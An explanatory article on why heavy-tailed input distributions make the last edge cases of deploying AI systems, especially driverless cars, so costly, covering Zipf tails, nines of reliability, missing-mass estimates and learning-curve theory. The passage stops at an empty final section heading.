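# Heavy-tailed inputs and the difficulty of the last fraction of edge cases in deploying AI

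## What heavy tails, edge cases and nines are

An AI system meets some situations constantly and others almost never. Many systems quickly learn to handle the common ones and then take years to become dependable, because the remaining situations are individually rare but so numerous that some keep turning up. Engineers call these rare situations the long tail or heavy tail. Driverless cars are the best-known example, but chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) have the same problem.

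Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, compares two scenes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). In the first, a pedestrian rests a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign. A car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and go. In the second, a road worker is holding the pole, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, which are all common in any good set of training data. The difference is whether the pole stands in the ground or in somebody's hand. Other clues, such as a high-visibility vest, might help, but the roadworks may be out of sight around a corner. A car that had learned only the first scene could stop briefly and then drive into the roadworks.

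### Situation types, Zipf exponents and nines

The two stop signs belong to different situation types. A situation type is a class of inputs that call for the same handling, and a system's input distribution is how often it encounters each type in use. This distribution depends on where and how people use the system. A taxi in a desert city and a lorry in a snowy one have different input distributions even if they run the same software.

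Rank the types from the commonest down and write p(k) for the frequency of the k-th. A simple model of a heavy tail, which goes back to the linguist George Zipf's work on word counts, is

p(k) = C · k^(−s)

where the constant C makes the frequencies add up to one and s is the Zipf exponent. A smaller s means a heavier tail. If s is 1 or less, the sum over an endless list of types is infinite, so the list has to stop somewhere.

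In a list of a million types with s = 1, the thousand most common types account for 52% of the probability. The other 999,000 account for 48%, although none of them appears more often than once in about 14,400 inputs. With s = 2, the same 999,000 types account for only 0.06%, and a developer could almost ignore them.

Reliability engineers measure success rates in nines, where each added nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as from 99% success to 99.9%. To see how nines depend on the tail, suppose that a system handles the K most common types of input perfectly and fails on all others. The table shows how large K must be, out of a million types, to reach each number of nines. For comparison, the top row has a light tail, in which each type is 1% rarer than the one before it.

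| Input distribution | 90% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each type 1% rarer than the last | 230 | 459 | 688 |
| Zipf, s = 2 | 6 | 61 | 608 |
| Zipf, s = 1.5 | 58 | about 5,100 | about 188,000 |
| Zipf, s = 1 | about 237,000 | about 866,000 | about 986,000 |

In the light-tailed case, each additional nine requires handling about 229 more types. In the Zipf cases, each nine instead multiplies the number of types the system must handle. For s above 1 and an endless list, the share of inputs outside the K most common types shrinks roughly as K^(1−s), so each nine multiplies K by roughly 10^(1/(s−1)), which is 10 for s = 2 and 100 for s = 1.5. (The factors in the table are somewhat smaller at s = 1.5 because the list ends at a million types.) This calculation crudely assumes that a system handles the K most common types perfectly and fails on all others, whereas real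 systems make mistakes on common types and often handle types they have never encountered. But it shows why a system can reach 90% quickly and still be far from 99.9%.

### A strict meaning and a loose one

Statisticians use "heavy tail" more narrowly. For a quantity X, such as the cost of a fire, they look at the survival probability P(X > x), the chance that X exceeds x. The distribution of X is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(λx) · P(X > x) is unbounded for every positive λ. The normal and exponential distributions are not heavy-tailed. Power laws, whose survival probability falls as x^(−(α−1)) for some exponent α, are heavy-tailed, and so is the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal.

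Situation types have no size, but their rank k can take the place of x. An endless Zipf list then passes the test for a heavy tail, but any finite list fails because its survival probability drops to zero at the last entry. The million types with s = 1 are therefore light-tailed in the strict sense, even though nearly half of their probability is in rare types. People who build AI systems usually use the term more loosely, to mean that rare types are so numerous that together they keep a substantial share of the probability. Koopman uses it this way, for "huge numbers of rare events" whose combined risk is too large to ignore.

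"Tail" can also refer to either the severity of harm or the frequency of problems. The discussion around *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, mentions both an insurer and a driverless car. The insurer faces a tail of harm. For an insurer, fires differ mainly in cost, and a few enormous claims can outweigh all the others. If claims followed a pure power law with α of 2 or less, their mean would be infinite and the average of past claims would be no guide to the future. In practice there is a ceiling, because losses stop growing once every insured building has burned down. The car faces a tail of frequency. Its rare problems differ in kind, so fixing one does nothing for the rest. The two tails can coincide, as when an unusual scene leads to a fatal crash, but they don't have to. They also require different work, because an insurer can hold reserves against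 a large claim without knowing which building will burn, while a developer has to know what a rare scene is to train a car on it.

### What counts as an edge case

"Edge case" has at least three meanings. In general engineering, it is a problem at an extreme, such as a value at its maximum or minimum, or at the boundary between two behaviours. (A "corner case" combines two or more of these.) In the driverless car industry, the term usually means a rare or unusual event. For safety work, Koopman proposes defining edge cases as things that are "under-represented (or entirely missing) in the training data".

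This last definition, the most useful one for learned systems, does not depend on how rare anybody thinks a situation is. Koopman's team once examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training had apparently included neither rain nor roadworks, so it had seen few yellow raincoats or safety vests, even though raincoats are common. Koopman accepts that, under this definition, every mistake a car makes is an edge case unless it results from broken equipment. Some critics think this makes the term meaningless.

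Researchers who collect unusual driving scenes have also moved towards defining rarity relative to driving data. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) defines it by how seldom a thing appears in that data, so pets count as rare even though they are common in daily life. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) used nuScenes, a popular public collection of scenes from Boston and Singapore, as its baseline. For several kinds of scene, it counted anything outside the most common 80% of nuScenes as "long-tail". Driving at night qualified because about 88% of nuScenes scenes are from daytime. Overtaking at more than 100 km/h also qualified because no vehicle in nuScenes goes much above 60 km/h, although such speeds are ordinary on German motorways, where Wagner and colleagues did some of their recording.

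A situation can be missing from the training data because it falls between the conditions the data covers or because it lies far from all of them. Koopman gives an example of each. If the training data is plotted as points on a plane, dry days form one cluster and wet days another. A road that is still damp after the rain has stopped lies between the clusters, and a frozen or flooded road lies far from both. A system might treat the damp road as fully dry or fully wet, more or less arbitrarily, and has no basis for handling the frozen or flooded one. Both situations are out-of-distribution, meaning that nobody collected data in those conditions.

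The other example is trying to learn the payouts of the American Powerball lottery from a million tickets. The odds of the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so the chance that the sample contains even one grand prize is about 0.3%. The sample probably misses the most important outcome, even though the tickets come from the right distribution, because that outcome is too rare for a sample of that size. Koopman's equivalent for driving is a dry road made slippery by spilled oil or sand.

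The distinction matters because the two problems have different fixes. If developers collected data only in sunshine, a few weeks of driving in the rain will fill the gap. More driving of the same kind will also turn up oil spills eventually, but only as often as they happen. The same scene can be either kind of problem, depending on how the data was collected. A hand-held stop sign is out-of-distribution for a car if its developers avoided roadworks while gathering data, and merely rare if they drove everywhere.

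### How heavy-tailed real inputs are

Word frequencies give the best evidence for a Zipf law. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested 24 datasets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, from earthquakes to book sales. They were fully convinced by only one, the number of times each word appears in *Moby Dick*. The distribution of these counts had an exponent of α = 1.95. If a word appears x times, its rank k is the number of words used at least as often, which is proportional to x^(−(α−1)). So x is proportional to k^(−1/(α−1)), which gives s = 1/0.95, or about 1.05, near the heavy end of the table above.

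However, the fit covers only the words that Melville used seven times or more, about 3,000 out of 18,855. It excludes the other 16,000 or so, which are the rare words that matter here. The published totals imply that these make up between 8% and 45% of the running text, a substantial share whatever curve they follow. But a word is only part of a chatbot's input. Two requests made of common words can need very different answers, and a request containing a rare word often needs no special handling.

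For driving, the usual evidence is a count of objects. The *nuScenes* dataset (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) has 1.4 million labelled boxes around objects of 23 classes. In *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, Jesse Mostipak of the data-tool company Voxel51 reports that the public part of the dataset has 493,322 labels for cars, 1,072 for strollers and 49 for ambulances, or about 10,000 car labels for every ambulance label. Even these counts make the rare classes look more common than they are. The dataset has two labelled frames per second, so one stroller is labelled many times as it passes, and *Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists just 63 separate strollers. Caesar and colleagues also chose interesting scenes by hand and deliberately looked for ambulances and animals.

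Embacher and colleagues tried to avoid that bias by pooling 423,798 images from 11 existing datasets and having people check every image for 90 rare classes, which took eight months. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images with public labels, and donkeys appear in only nine. Some selection remains because one of the 11 sources, nuScenes, uses hand-picked scenes. Even so, the rare classes are often about ten times scarcer than in an earlier collection that had searched for unusual scenes.

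Such counts prove only imbalance, which is a weaker property than a heavy tail. The 30 rarest classes together appear in at most about 2% of the images, and the list ends at 90 classes because its compilers stopped there. A fixed list of classes cannot show whether there are thousands more types that together hold a substantial share of the probability.

Waymo, the driverless car company, has measured the long-tail share of driving more directly. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic search for difficult or unusual scenes over logs of 6,391,012 miles. The search picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about three in ten of those, leaving 0.03% of the driving, or roughly one mile in 3,000. That share is small but not negligible for a fleet that drives thousands of miles a day. It also depends on Waymo's own criteria, whereas the cutoff that Wagner and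 colleagues used can put up to 20% of driving in the tail. Estimates of how much driving is "long-tail" can therefore differ by a factor of several hundred because of the definition alone.

One study applies the strict meaning to driving. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, collected recordings of human drivers from Germany, the United States and China, and of automated vehicles from the United States and Europe. They trained a neural network to predict each vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation for the prediction. Dividing the actual error by that standard deviation gives a residual z, a measure of how surprising the vehicle's movement was. Chen and colleagues found that the residuals roughly follow

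P(|z| > x) = (1 + x/a)^(−1/|k|)

where a sets the scale and a larger |k| means a heavier tail. The curve accounts for about 97% of the variance on average and 74% in the worst case. A normal distribution, the usual assumption in traffic simulators, does far worse. Residuals beyond five standard deviations were on average some 70,000 times as frequent as it predicts. The difference showed up in simulated traffic as well. With normal noise, simulated human drivers covered 35.3 million miles without a crash. With the shifted power law they crashed 3.1 times per million miles, against about 2 in reality.

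The simulation result is good evidence that the normal distribution is wrong for this purpose, but the evidence for a power law is weaker. In some datasets the fitted curve is barely a power law. For one set of American cruise-control recordings, the fit has a = 75 and |k| = 0.041, which makes the curve almost the same as an exponential at moderate residuals, and an exponential is not heavy-tailed. The same fit puts about a fifth of the residuals beyond five standard deviations. By Chebyshev's inequality, no distribution can have more than 1/25 of its probability that far out if the standard deviations are right, so the network's predicted spread must have been too small there, and part of the apparent tail comes from that error. Chen and colleagues also fitted their own curve to each dataset but left the alternatives, the Laplace and Student's t distributions, in a fixed form, and they did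 not try a lognormal. Seven of their nine automated datasets record adaptive cruise control or similar driver assistance, not driverless cars. The residuals also measure only how sharply a vehicle speeds up, brakes or swerves, not how many kinds of situation occur on the road.

### Why a power law is hard to recognise

The missing lognormal matters because data can look like a power law without following one. The traditional way to recognise a power law is to plot frequency against size on logarithmic axes and look for a straight line. Clauset and colleagues warn that a line can account for a large fraction of the variance even when the data follow some other distribution, so Chen and colleagues' 97% is not evidence for a power law.

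On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −α. The lognormal density is proportional to (1/x) · exp(−(ln x − μ)²/2σ²), which is a parabola on the same axes. If σ is large, the parabola is very flat, and a short piece of it looks straight. Suppose the two curves touch at some size x₀, with the same height and slope. At any other size x, the power law is higher by a factor of exp(d²/2σ²), where d = ln(x/x₀). With σ = 3, the curves differ by about a third at ten times x₀, which is easy to miss in noisy data. The factor is 14 at a thousand times x₀ and nearly 1,600 at a hundred thousand times.

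Two curves that agree wherever there are data can give very different probabilities for events nobody has seen yet. Clauset and colleagues could rule out the lognormal as an alternative to a power law in only one of their 24 datasets, the sizes of web downloads. If a developer wants to know how many failures remain after ten million miles, the answer depends on which curve they choose. It is safer to say that an input distribution has many rare types, which one can check, than that it follows a power law with a particular exponent.

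### How finely to divide situations

Even the number of types is partly a choice, and it affects the measured imbalance. In KITTI, an older driving dataset with 8 classes, the most common class has 36 times as many labels as the rarest. In nuScenes, with its full 23 classes, the ratio is about 10,000, and Caesar and colleagues, who built the dataset, attribute the imbalance to their finer classes. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) used 18 classes of the same data and found a ratio of 1,670.

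Merging classes can also hide a tail. The official nuScenes benchmark drops the rarest classes and merges others, leaving ten. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all become "pedestrian", and since most pedestrians are adults, a detector can score well on the merged class while missing children. There is also no natural point at which to stop splitting classes. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) gives the example of irregularly shaped vehicles, which are rare even though "vehicle" is one of the most common labels.

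The choice of what to count as a type matters even more when features combine. If twenty yes-or-no features describe a road scene (rain, a cyclist, a lane closure and so on), and each is present one time in ten, independently of the others, then 32% of scenes have three or more features. These scenes are spread over about a million combinations, none of which occurs more than about once in 6,000 scenes. An analyst who counts every combination as a type therefore finds an extremely heavy tail, while one who counts each feature as a type finds twenty common types.

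When types are defined by handling, two scenes belong to different types if and only if the right response differs. Rain and a cyclist together may only require more of the caution that each requires alone, in which case the combination is not a new type. A person, a pole and a stop sign together do form a new type, because no amount of practice with each separately shows that a hand-held sign means "stay". How heavy the tail is therefore depends on how often ordinary things combine into something that needs its own response. Nobody has a good count of such combinations for driving, let alone for conversation.

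### When rare failures dominate the harm

The expected harm from a type of failure is its frequency times the average harm it does, so a rare failure can matter more than a common one. Suppose a driverless car brakes for no reason 1,000 times per million miles, causing $10 worth of delay and discomfort each time. That comes to $10,000 per million miles. Suppose also that once in ten million miles the car misreads a hand-held stop sign and drives into the roadworks, at an average cost of $5 million. That comes to $500,000 per million miles, fifty times as much, from a failure that would never occur in most test programmes.

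Suppose instead that the car makes the opposite mistake and waits too long at the sign, blocking the lane at a cost of $200. If this failure is just as rare, it costs $20 per million miles, and the unnecessary braking deserves attention instead. The rare failure is 10,000 times rarer than the common one, so it dominates only if it does more than 10,000 times the harm, which means more than $100,000. In much ordinary software, rare failures fall below that threshold. As commenters on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* point out, the big technology companies' programs are full of bugs but still enormously valuable.

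Rare failures can also dominate the total cost when they are mild but numerous. Suppose the car has 20,000 different failures that cost $200 each time they occur, and each occurs once in ten million miles. Together they occur 2,000 times per million miles and cost $400,000. The rare failures dominate again, without a single serious accident, and an engineer who finds and fixes one of them saves $20 per million miles.

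## Why unseen situations run out so slowly

Fixing rare failures one at a time works if there are few different ones. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) showed how much their number matters by comparing two test programmes for a driverless car. In both, the car encounters an unsafe surprise about once every million miles. It drives a billion test miles, roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world, and engineers then fix every surprise it met.

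The first programme has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Over a billion miles, the car meets every type about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second programme has 100,000 types, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Over the same distance, the car again meets about 1,000 surprises, but almost every one is a new type, so they cover only 1% of the types. After about a thousand repairs, the car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

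Koopman calls this limit the heavy-tail testing ceiling. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a post on Koopman's blog from the same year, applies it to the "drive/fail/fix" process, in which developers drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. If real-world surprises have a heavy enough tail, this process may never make a car acceptably safe.

### Counting repeats

Before testing, nobody could tell the two cars apart by their failure rates, which are the same. The difference shows up in how often surprises repeat. The quantity to estimate is the unseen share, the probability that the next surprise belongs to a type that nobody has met so far. Statisticians call it the missing mass. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), and biologists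 now use it to decide how many more genomes to sequence. The Good-Turing estimate is

unseen share ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

In Koopman's first programme, 1,000 surprises are spread over 100 types, so almost certainly no type appears exactly once and the estimate is zero, close to the true unseen share of 0.005%. In the second, about 990 types appear once, so the estimate is 990/1,000, or 99%, which matches the true share.

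The engineers could find out which programme they were in long before a billion miles, by checking whether any type of surprise had occurred twice. After 30 surprises, or about 30 million miles, the chance of this is more than 99% for the first car and 0.4% for the second.

A type with frequency p(k) appears exactly once in n observations with probability n · p(k) · (1 − p(k))^(n−1). Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives the estimate's expected value, the sum of p(k) · (1 − p(k))^(n−1). The estimate works because this sum is also the expected unseen share after n − 1 observations, one fewer than were made.

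The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share is more trustworthy when it is large than when it is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62/n after n surprises, whatever the distribution. With 1,000 surprises, the typical error is at most 2.5 percentage points, which hardly matters if 99% is unseen but matters a great deal if the true figure is near zero. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) measures the error as a proportion of the unseen share. By that measure, Good-Turing works for heavy, roughly power-law tails but can fail for light ones, and no method works for every distribution. An estimate of zero after 1,000 surprises could mean an unseen share of 0.005% or of 0.1%, which is 20 times as large.

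The estimate also depends on what the engineers count as a repeat. Koopman lists several cases similar to the hand-held stop sign: a school crossing guard's paddle held loosely at the side and a stop sign folded against a school bus, both of which a car should ignore, and a student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. An engineer who groups all of these as "unusual stop signs" will record many repeats and conclude that little is left to find, which is right only if one fix handles them all.

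### How fast the unseen share falls

Koopman's types are all equally rare, which keeps the arithmetic simple. In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) works out the general case for any learner that masters a type after seeing it once.

Suppose that a system trains on D examples, drawn independently from its input distribution. The chance that none of them belongs to type k is (1 − p(k))^D. The chance that the next input does belong to type k is p(k). Multiplying the two gives the chance that the next input is of type k and the system has never met that type. The sum over all types is the expected unseen share:

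U(D) = Σ p(k) · (1 − p(k))^D ≈ Σ p(k) · e^(−D·p(k))

This is an average over all the training sets the system might have received, but the unseen share for a single large training set is rarely far from it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes an upper bound of e^(−ε²D) on the chance that the unseen share exceeds its average by ε or more, where D is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, the chance of exceeding the average by at least five percentage points is less than one in 70 billion.

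If there are K equally common types, each has p(k) = 1/K, and the formula becomes U(D) ≈ e^(−D/K), so the unseen share falls exponentially as D grows. Each additional nine means cutting that share tenfold, which takes another K ln 10 ≈ 2.3K examples however many nines the system already has.

Both of Koopman's programmes fit this case, with surprises in place of examples. With 100 types, each nine takes 230 surprises, or 230 million miles of driving. With 100,000 types, it takes 230,000 surprises, or 230 billion miles, about 5,750 round trips on every road in the world. More driving would eventually get the second programme past its ceiling, but no company could drive that far.

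Now suppose instead that p(k) = C · k^(−s), with s above 1 and an endless list of types. After D examples, the training set holds about D · p(k) examples of type k. If that number is well above one, the type has almost certainly appeared. If it is well below one, the type almost certainly has not. The border lies at the rank k* where D · C · k*^(−s) = 1, which gives

k* = (C · D)^(1/s)

The unseen share is roughly the total frequency of the types beyond k*. Replacing the sum over those types with an integral gives C · k*^(1−s)/(s − 1). Substituting for k* then gives

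U(D) ∝ D^(−(1 − 1/s))

Novikov does the whole integral instead of using a sharp border and gets the same exponent, with a constant of C^(1/s) · Γ(1 − 1/s)/s in front, where Γ is the gamma function. (Novikov writes s as 1 + β, so the exponent appears there as β/(1 + β), which is the same number.)

Cutting the unseen share to a tenth therefore takes 10^(s/(s−1)) times as much data. That is 100 times as much for s = 2, 1,000 times for s = 1.5 and 100,000 times for s = 1.25.

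### What a nine costs

The table gives the number of examples needed to bring the unseen share down to each level. The Zipf rows assume an endless list.

| Input distribution | 10% unseen | 1% unseen | 0.1% unseen | Data for the next nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million equally common types | 2.3 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million | 2.3 million more |
| Each type 1% rarer than the last | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times as much |
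| Zipf, s = 2 | 48 | 4,800 | 480,000 | 100 times as much |
| Zipf, s = 1.5 | 830 | 830,000 | 830 million | 1,000 times as much |
| Zipf, s = 1.25 | 150,000 | 15 billion | 1.5 quadrillion | 100,000 times as much |

The data needed grows faster than the number of types because each further type is also harder to find. With s = 2, each extra nine requires going ten times further down the list, where types are 100 times as rare and so take about 100 times as much data to find. With a light tail, each nine adds few types, but the last of them is ten times as rare as the last type in the previous nine, so the data needed still grows about tenfold. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, shows that no endless list of types can do lastingly better than this tenfold growth. Only if the list ends can each extra nine take a fixed amount of additional data.

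Early progress is also fast when inputs are heavy-tailed. With a Zipf distribution and s = 1.5, a system needs 830 examples to encounter the types that make up 90% of its inputs, while a system with a million equally common types needs 2.3 million. To reach 99.9%, however, the Zipf system needs 120 times as much data as the other. A developer who judged the remaining work by how quickly the system reached 90% would badly underestimate it.

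The largest figures in the table should not be taken literally. With s = 1.25, an unseen share of 0.1% implies a list of some 400 billion types that matter, and real lists may be much shorter. If a list is finite, the unseen share eventually falls exponentially again. For example, with s = 1 and exactly a million types, the first four nines take about 2 million, 18 million, 42 million and 69 million examples. Each later nine takes roughly 25 million more, which is still a lot, but the total no longer multiplies. Hutter found the same pattern when applying the formula to the word counts of a real book. The curve followed a power law for a while and then dropped faster, because the book has a limited number of different words.

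Koopman thinks the list of driving edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, and writes that companies have learned this after spending tens of billions of dollars. Koopman therefore judges success by whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the risk from the rest, which means deciding which column of the table is good enough.

### Do real networks learn this way?

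Novikov's paper credits two earlier derivations of the exponent 1 − 1/s, both from machine learning. Hutter derived it for a program that memorises every example and fails on anything new. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives it for neural networks, assuming that a network's abilities come in separate units, called quanta, and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first.

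Michaud and colleagues then tested the idea on an artificial task. They gave a network strings of 100 bits, each with a label that picked out one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to tell whether three particular bits added up to an odd or an even number. The subtasks' frequencies followed Zipf's law with s = 1.4. As the training set grew, the network switched quite suddenly from failing a subtask to solving it, and it learned the subtasks roughly in order from most to least frequent. The average error fell smoothly, in line with the predicted power law, because it combined hundreds of these jumps.

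This shows that a network can learn as the formula assumes, but Michaud and colleagues designed the task so that learning one subtask hardly helps with another. When they compared language models of different sizes, a few word predictions improved in a single jump, but most improved at several sizes. A typical prediction seems to draw on several abilities, so there is no single moment when the model has encountered the right type.

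A power-law learning curve does not prove that the inputs are heavy-tailed. Novikov shows that a network trained repeatedly on one fixed set of examples can produce the same curve if it corrects some parts of its error much faster than others. The curve can also come from averaging over many learners that improve exponentially at different speeds. A developer has to look at which inputs a system fails on to know whether rare types are limiting its performance.

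### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, describes the effort that reliability takes differently. He told Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that progress is a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". In about 2014, he had taken a faultless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car and thought the technology was very close. Tesla then got through two or three nines during his five years there, with more still to go.

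Karpathy calls the difference between an impressive demonstration and a dependable service the demo-to-product gap. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine of reliability. Its success rate in ordinary use may be lower, because whoever stages it can choose the route, the weather and the time of day, and so meet far fewer rare situations than a customer does. Karpathy thinks the gap is widest where failures do serious harm, as in driving or software that holds people's personal data, but not in a program somebody writes for fun.

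Engineers disagree about how much work each additional nine takes. *The March of Nines*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly in The Technium, reports two versions of workplace folklore: each nine takes as much work as the last, or ten times as much. If work is measured by the number of examples needed, the first version is right when all types are equally common, and the second is right when the distribution has a light tail. Both underestimate the work for the Zipf distributions in the table.

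Karpathy's rule can still be right if work is measured in tenfold increases in data rather than in examples. Each nine then takes two such increases with s = 2, three with s = 1.5, and five with s = 1.25, no matter how many nines came before. A company whose data grows by the same percentage every year would gain nines at a steady pace, though possibly a slow one. If its data doubles every year, each nine takes 6.6 years with s = 2 and ten years with s = 1.5.

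The two also agree if methods improve. Better sensors, networks and ways of finding rare scenes all reduce the data that each nine requires. If these improvements keep up with the growing difficulty of the tail, each nine takes about the same effort. Better methods probably explain more of Tesla's progress than data alone. With s = 2, two or three nines in five years would have taken between 10,000 and a million times as much data, and a heavier tail would have required even more. But Karpathy was recalling a rough number, so we cannot work out an exponent from it.

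Kelly's further claim, that only a new way of working can reach the next nine, is too strong. Collecting more of the same data works when all types of situation are equally common. It also works with a Zipf tail, but the next nine then takes 100 or 1,000 times as much data. A new method becomes necessary when that is more data than anyone can collect, which for s = 1.5 happens after very few nines.

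### What changes when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that one sight of a type is enough to master it. If a system needs 100 examples of each type instead, it needs on the order of 100 times as much data to reach any given nine. But Michaud and colleagues show that the exponent stays the same, so the step from one nine to the next multiplies the data by the same factor as before. (Noise in training is more damaging, because it can worsen the exponent itself.)

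Forgetting is worse than slow learning because it caps the success rate. Novikov considers a system that learns an unfamiliar type of situation with probability w each time it encounters one, and forgets a familiar type with probability u each time it encounters one. Its success rate levels off at w/(w + u). If it always learns a type on the first encounter but forgets a familiar one in 1 out of 1,000 encounters, it levels off at 99.9%, however much data it gets. In driverless cars, Koopman notes, training on a known edge case sometimes fails to fix it. Koopman suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network handles everything from camera images to driving decisions, because it can be hard to work out which new data would correct a bad behavior.

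The assumption that nothing carries over from one type to another is the most pessimistic. Real systems often handle unseen types correctly, so their failure rate can be far below the unseen share. But this does not necessarily reduce the factor by which the data must grow for each further nine. If a system correctly handles a constant 90% of inputs of unseen types, its failure rate is a tenth of U(D). That adds one nine of reliability, but each further nine still multiplies the data required by the same factor as before. The factor shrinks only if the system gets better at unfamiliar types as it learns more.

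Theorists have built toy models of both outcomes. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, generated data from an artificial grammar that expands a category into symbols and each of those into further symbols. Some expansion rules were much rarer than others. One grammar could produce about 390,000 different inputs, but the networks generalised from far fewer examples because they learned the rules instead of the inputs. Even so, once a network had enough data to pick up the common rules, its error in naming the category fell with the exponent 1 − 1/s, just as for Hutter's memorising program, because the rules themselves were heavy-tailed and the network still needed examples of every rare one.

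When the task was predicting the next symbol, as language models do, the exponent depended on the grammar's layered structure, not on s. Rare rules affected only the finer details of the curve. The same heavy-tailed data can therefore make each extra nine of reliability hard to gain on one task but not on another.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, found a larger benefit from sharing. Their small network had to learn 1,024 features with Zipf frequencies. When it had room to store each feature separately, it learned them one after another. For s = 1.1, and with every feature equally important, the exponent was 0.09, which again equals 1 − 1/s. At that rate, each tenfold cut in error takes 10^11 times as much training. When they stored the features in half the space or less, so that their representations overlapped, the network learned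 them in parallel. The exponent rose to about 1 for every frequency distribution they tried, so each tenfold cut in error took about ten times as much training.

That would make even a very heavy tail quick to learn, but the benefit lasted only through the middle of training. Later the error levelled off because the squeezed network did not have enough room to store everything accurately. The result explains how a network can learn rare features much sooner than their frequencies suggest, but it explains little about the last nines of reliability. The network also learned only to scale each feature by a fixed number, which is much simpler than knowing what a hand-held stop sign means.

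Skills can also build on each other. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model of Michaud and colleagues usually underestimates how fast real networks improve with more training steps. It proposes a "domino" model in which each skill becomes learnable once the previous one has been learned, and then takes about the same time to learn with common training methods. Each additional nine would then multiply training steps by 10^(1/(s−1)). For s = 2, that is 10, compared with 100 in the model of Michaud and colleagues. This affects only the length of training, and a network still cannot learn from examples missing from its data.

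Even the number of types depends partly on the learner. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 English texts into Chinese, French and German and measured how each version would change a language model's parameters in training. In weak models, a text and its translation pushed the parameters in different directions. In stronger models the directions were much more alike, so the two versions worked more like copies of one example. A stronger model therefore has fewer types to learn, but it also learns less from each extra document, because more of them repeat something it already knows. D in the formula is the number of independent examples, which may be far less than the number of documents.

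Finally, new vehicles, road layouts and customs keep adding types, whereas the formula assumes a fixed set. Suppose that 0.1% of a car's inputs shift to new types every month, and that its developers need a month to collect examples and retrain. At any moment, about 0.1% of inputs belong to types the car has not learned, even if it has learned every older one. If it fails on those inputs, it can never handle more than about 99.9% of inputs correctly. More old data would not help, because the new types did not exist when it was collected. The developers would have to retrain faster or build a car that can handle unfamiliar types.

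## Why a system learns little from rare examples

A system may fail to learn a rare type of situation even when the training data contains it. The formula for the unseen share assumes that one example of a type, or some fixed number, is enough to learn it. But a neural network may need more examples of a type the rarer it is.

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In training, software runs a small batch of examples through the network and measures the loss, a score for how wrong the outputs are. It then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Finally, it moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch.

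### How little a rare type counts in the average

The training loss is an average over examples, so a type of example with frequency p contributes only p times its own loss. Suppose a network gets a one-in-a-million type completely wrong, with a loss of 10 each time, and has an average loss of 0.1 on everything else. Eliminating the rare failure would lower the overall average by 0.00001, the same as reducing the loss on everything else by 0.01%.

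The average also doesn't reflect how much harm each mistake does unless someone builds that in. In the earlier example, needless braking was 10,000 times as common as misreading a hand-held stop sign but did far less damage overall. If both mistakes have the same loss, training gives needless braking 10,000 times as much weight.

When a network is too small to learn everything, it learns the rare types poorly. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple network that has to share a limited number of internal features among several tasks. The paper defines a feature's utility as the frequency of its task times the amount by which the feature reduces that task's error. The network reaches the lowest average loss by keeping the features with the highest utility and dropping the rest, so a minor refinement to a common task can displace the central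 feature of a rare one. In the paper's experiments with 32 tasks, narrow networks did badly on the rare tasks, and training them for ten times as long did not help.

A developer who watches only a language model's average loss can also see steady progress while many rare tokens (words or parts of words, each in a particular context) have not improved at all. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed individual tokens through more than 110 training runs. The loss on a typical token stayed high, dropped within a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The drop generally came later for rarer tokens. The average loss over all tokens still followed a smooth power law, much like the one that Michaud and colleagues got from their artificial subtasks.

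### The curse of rarity

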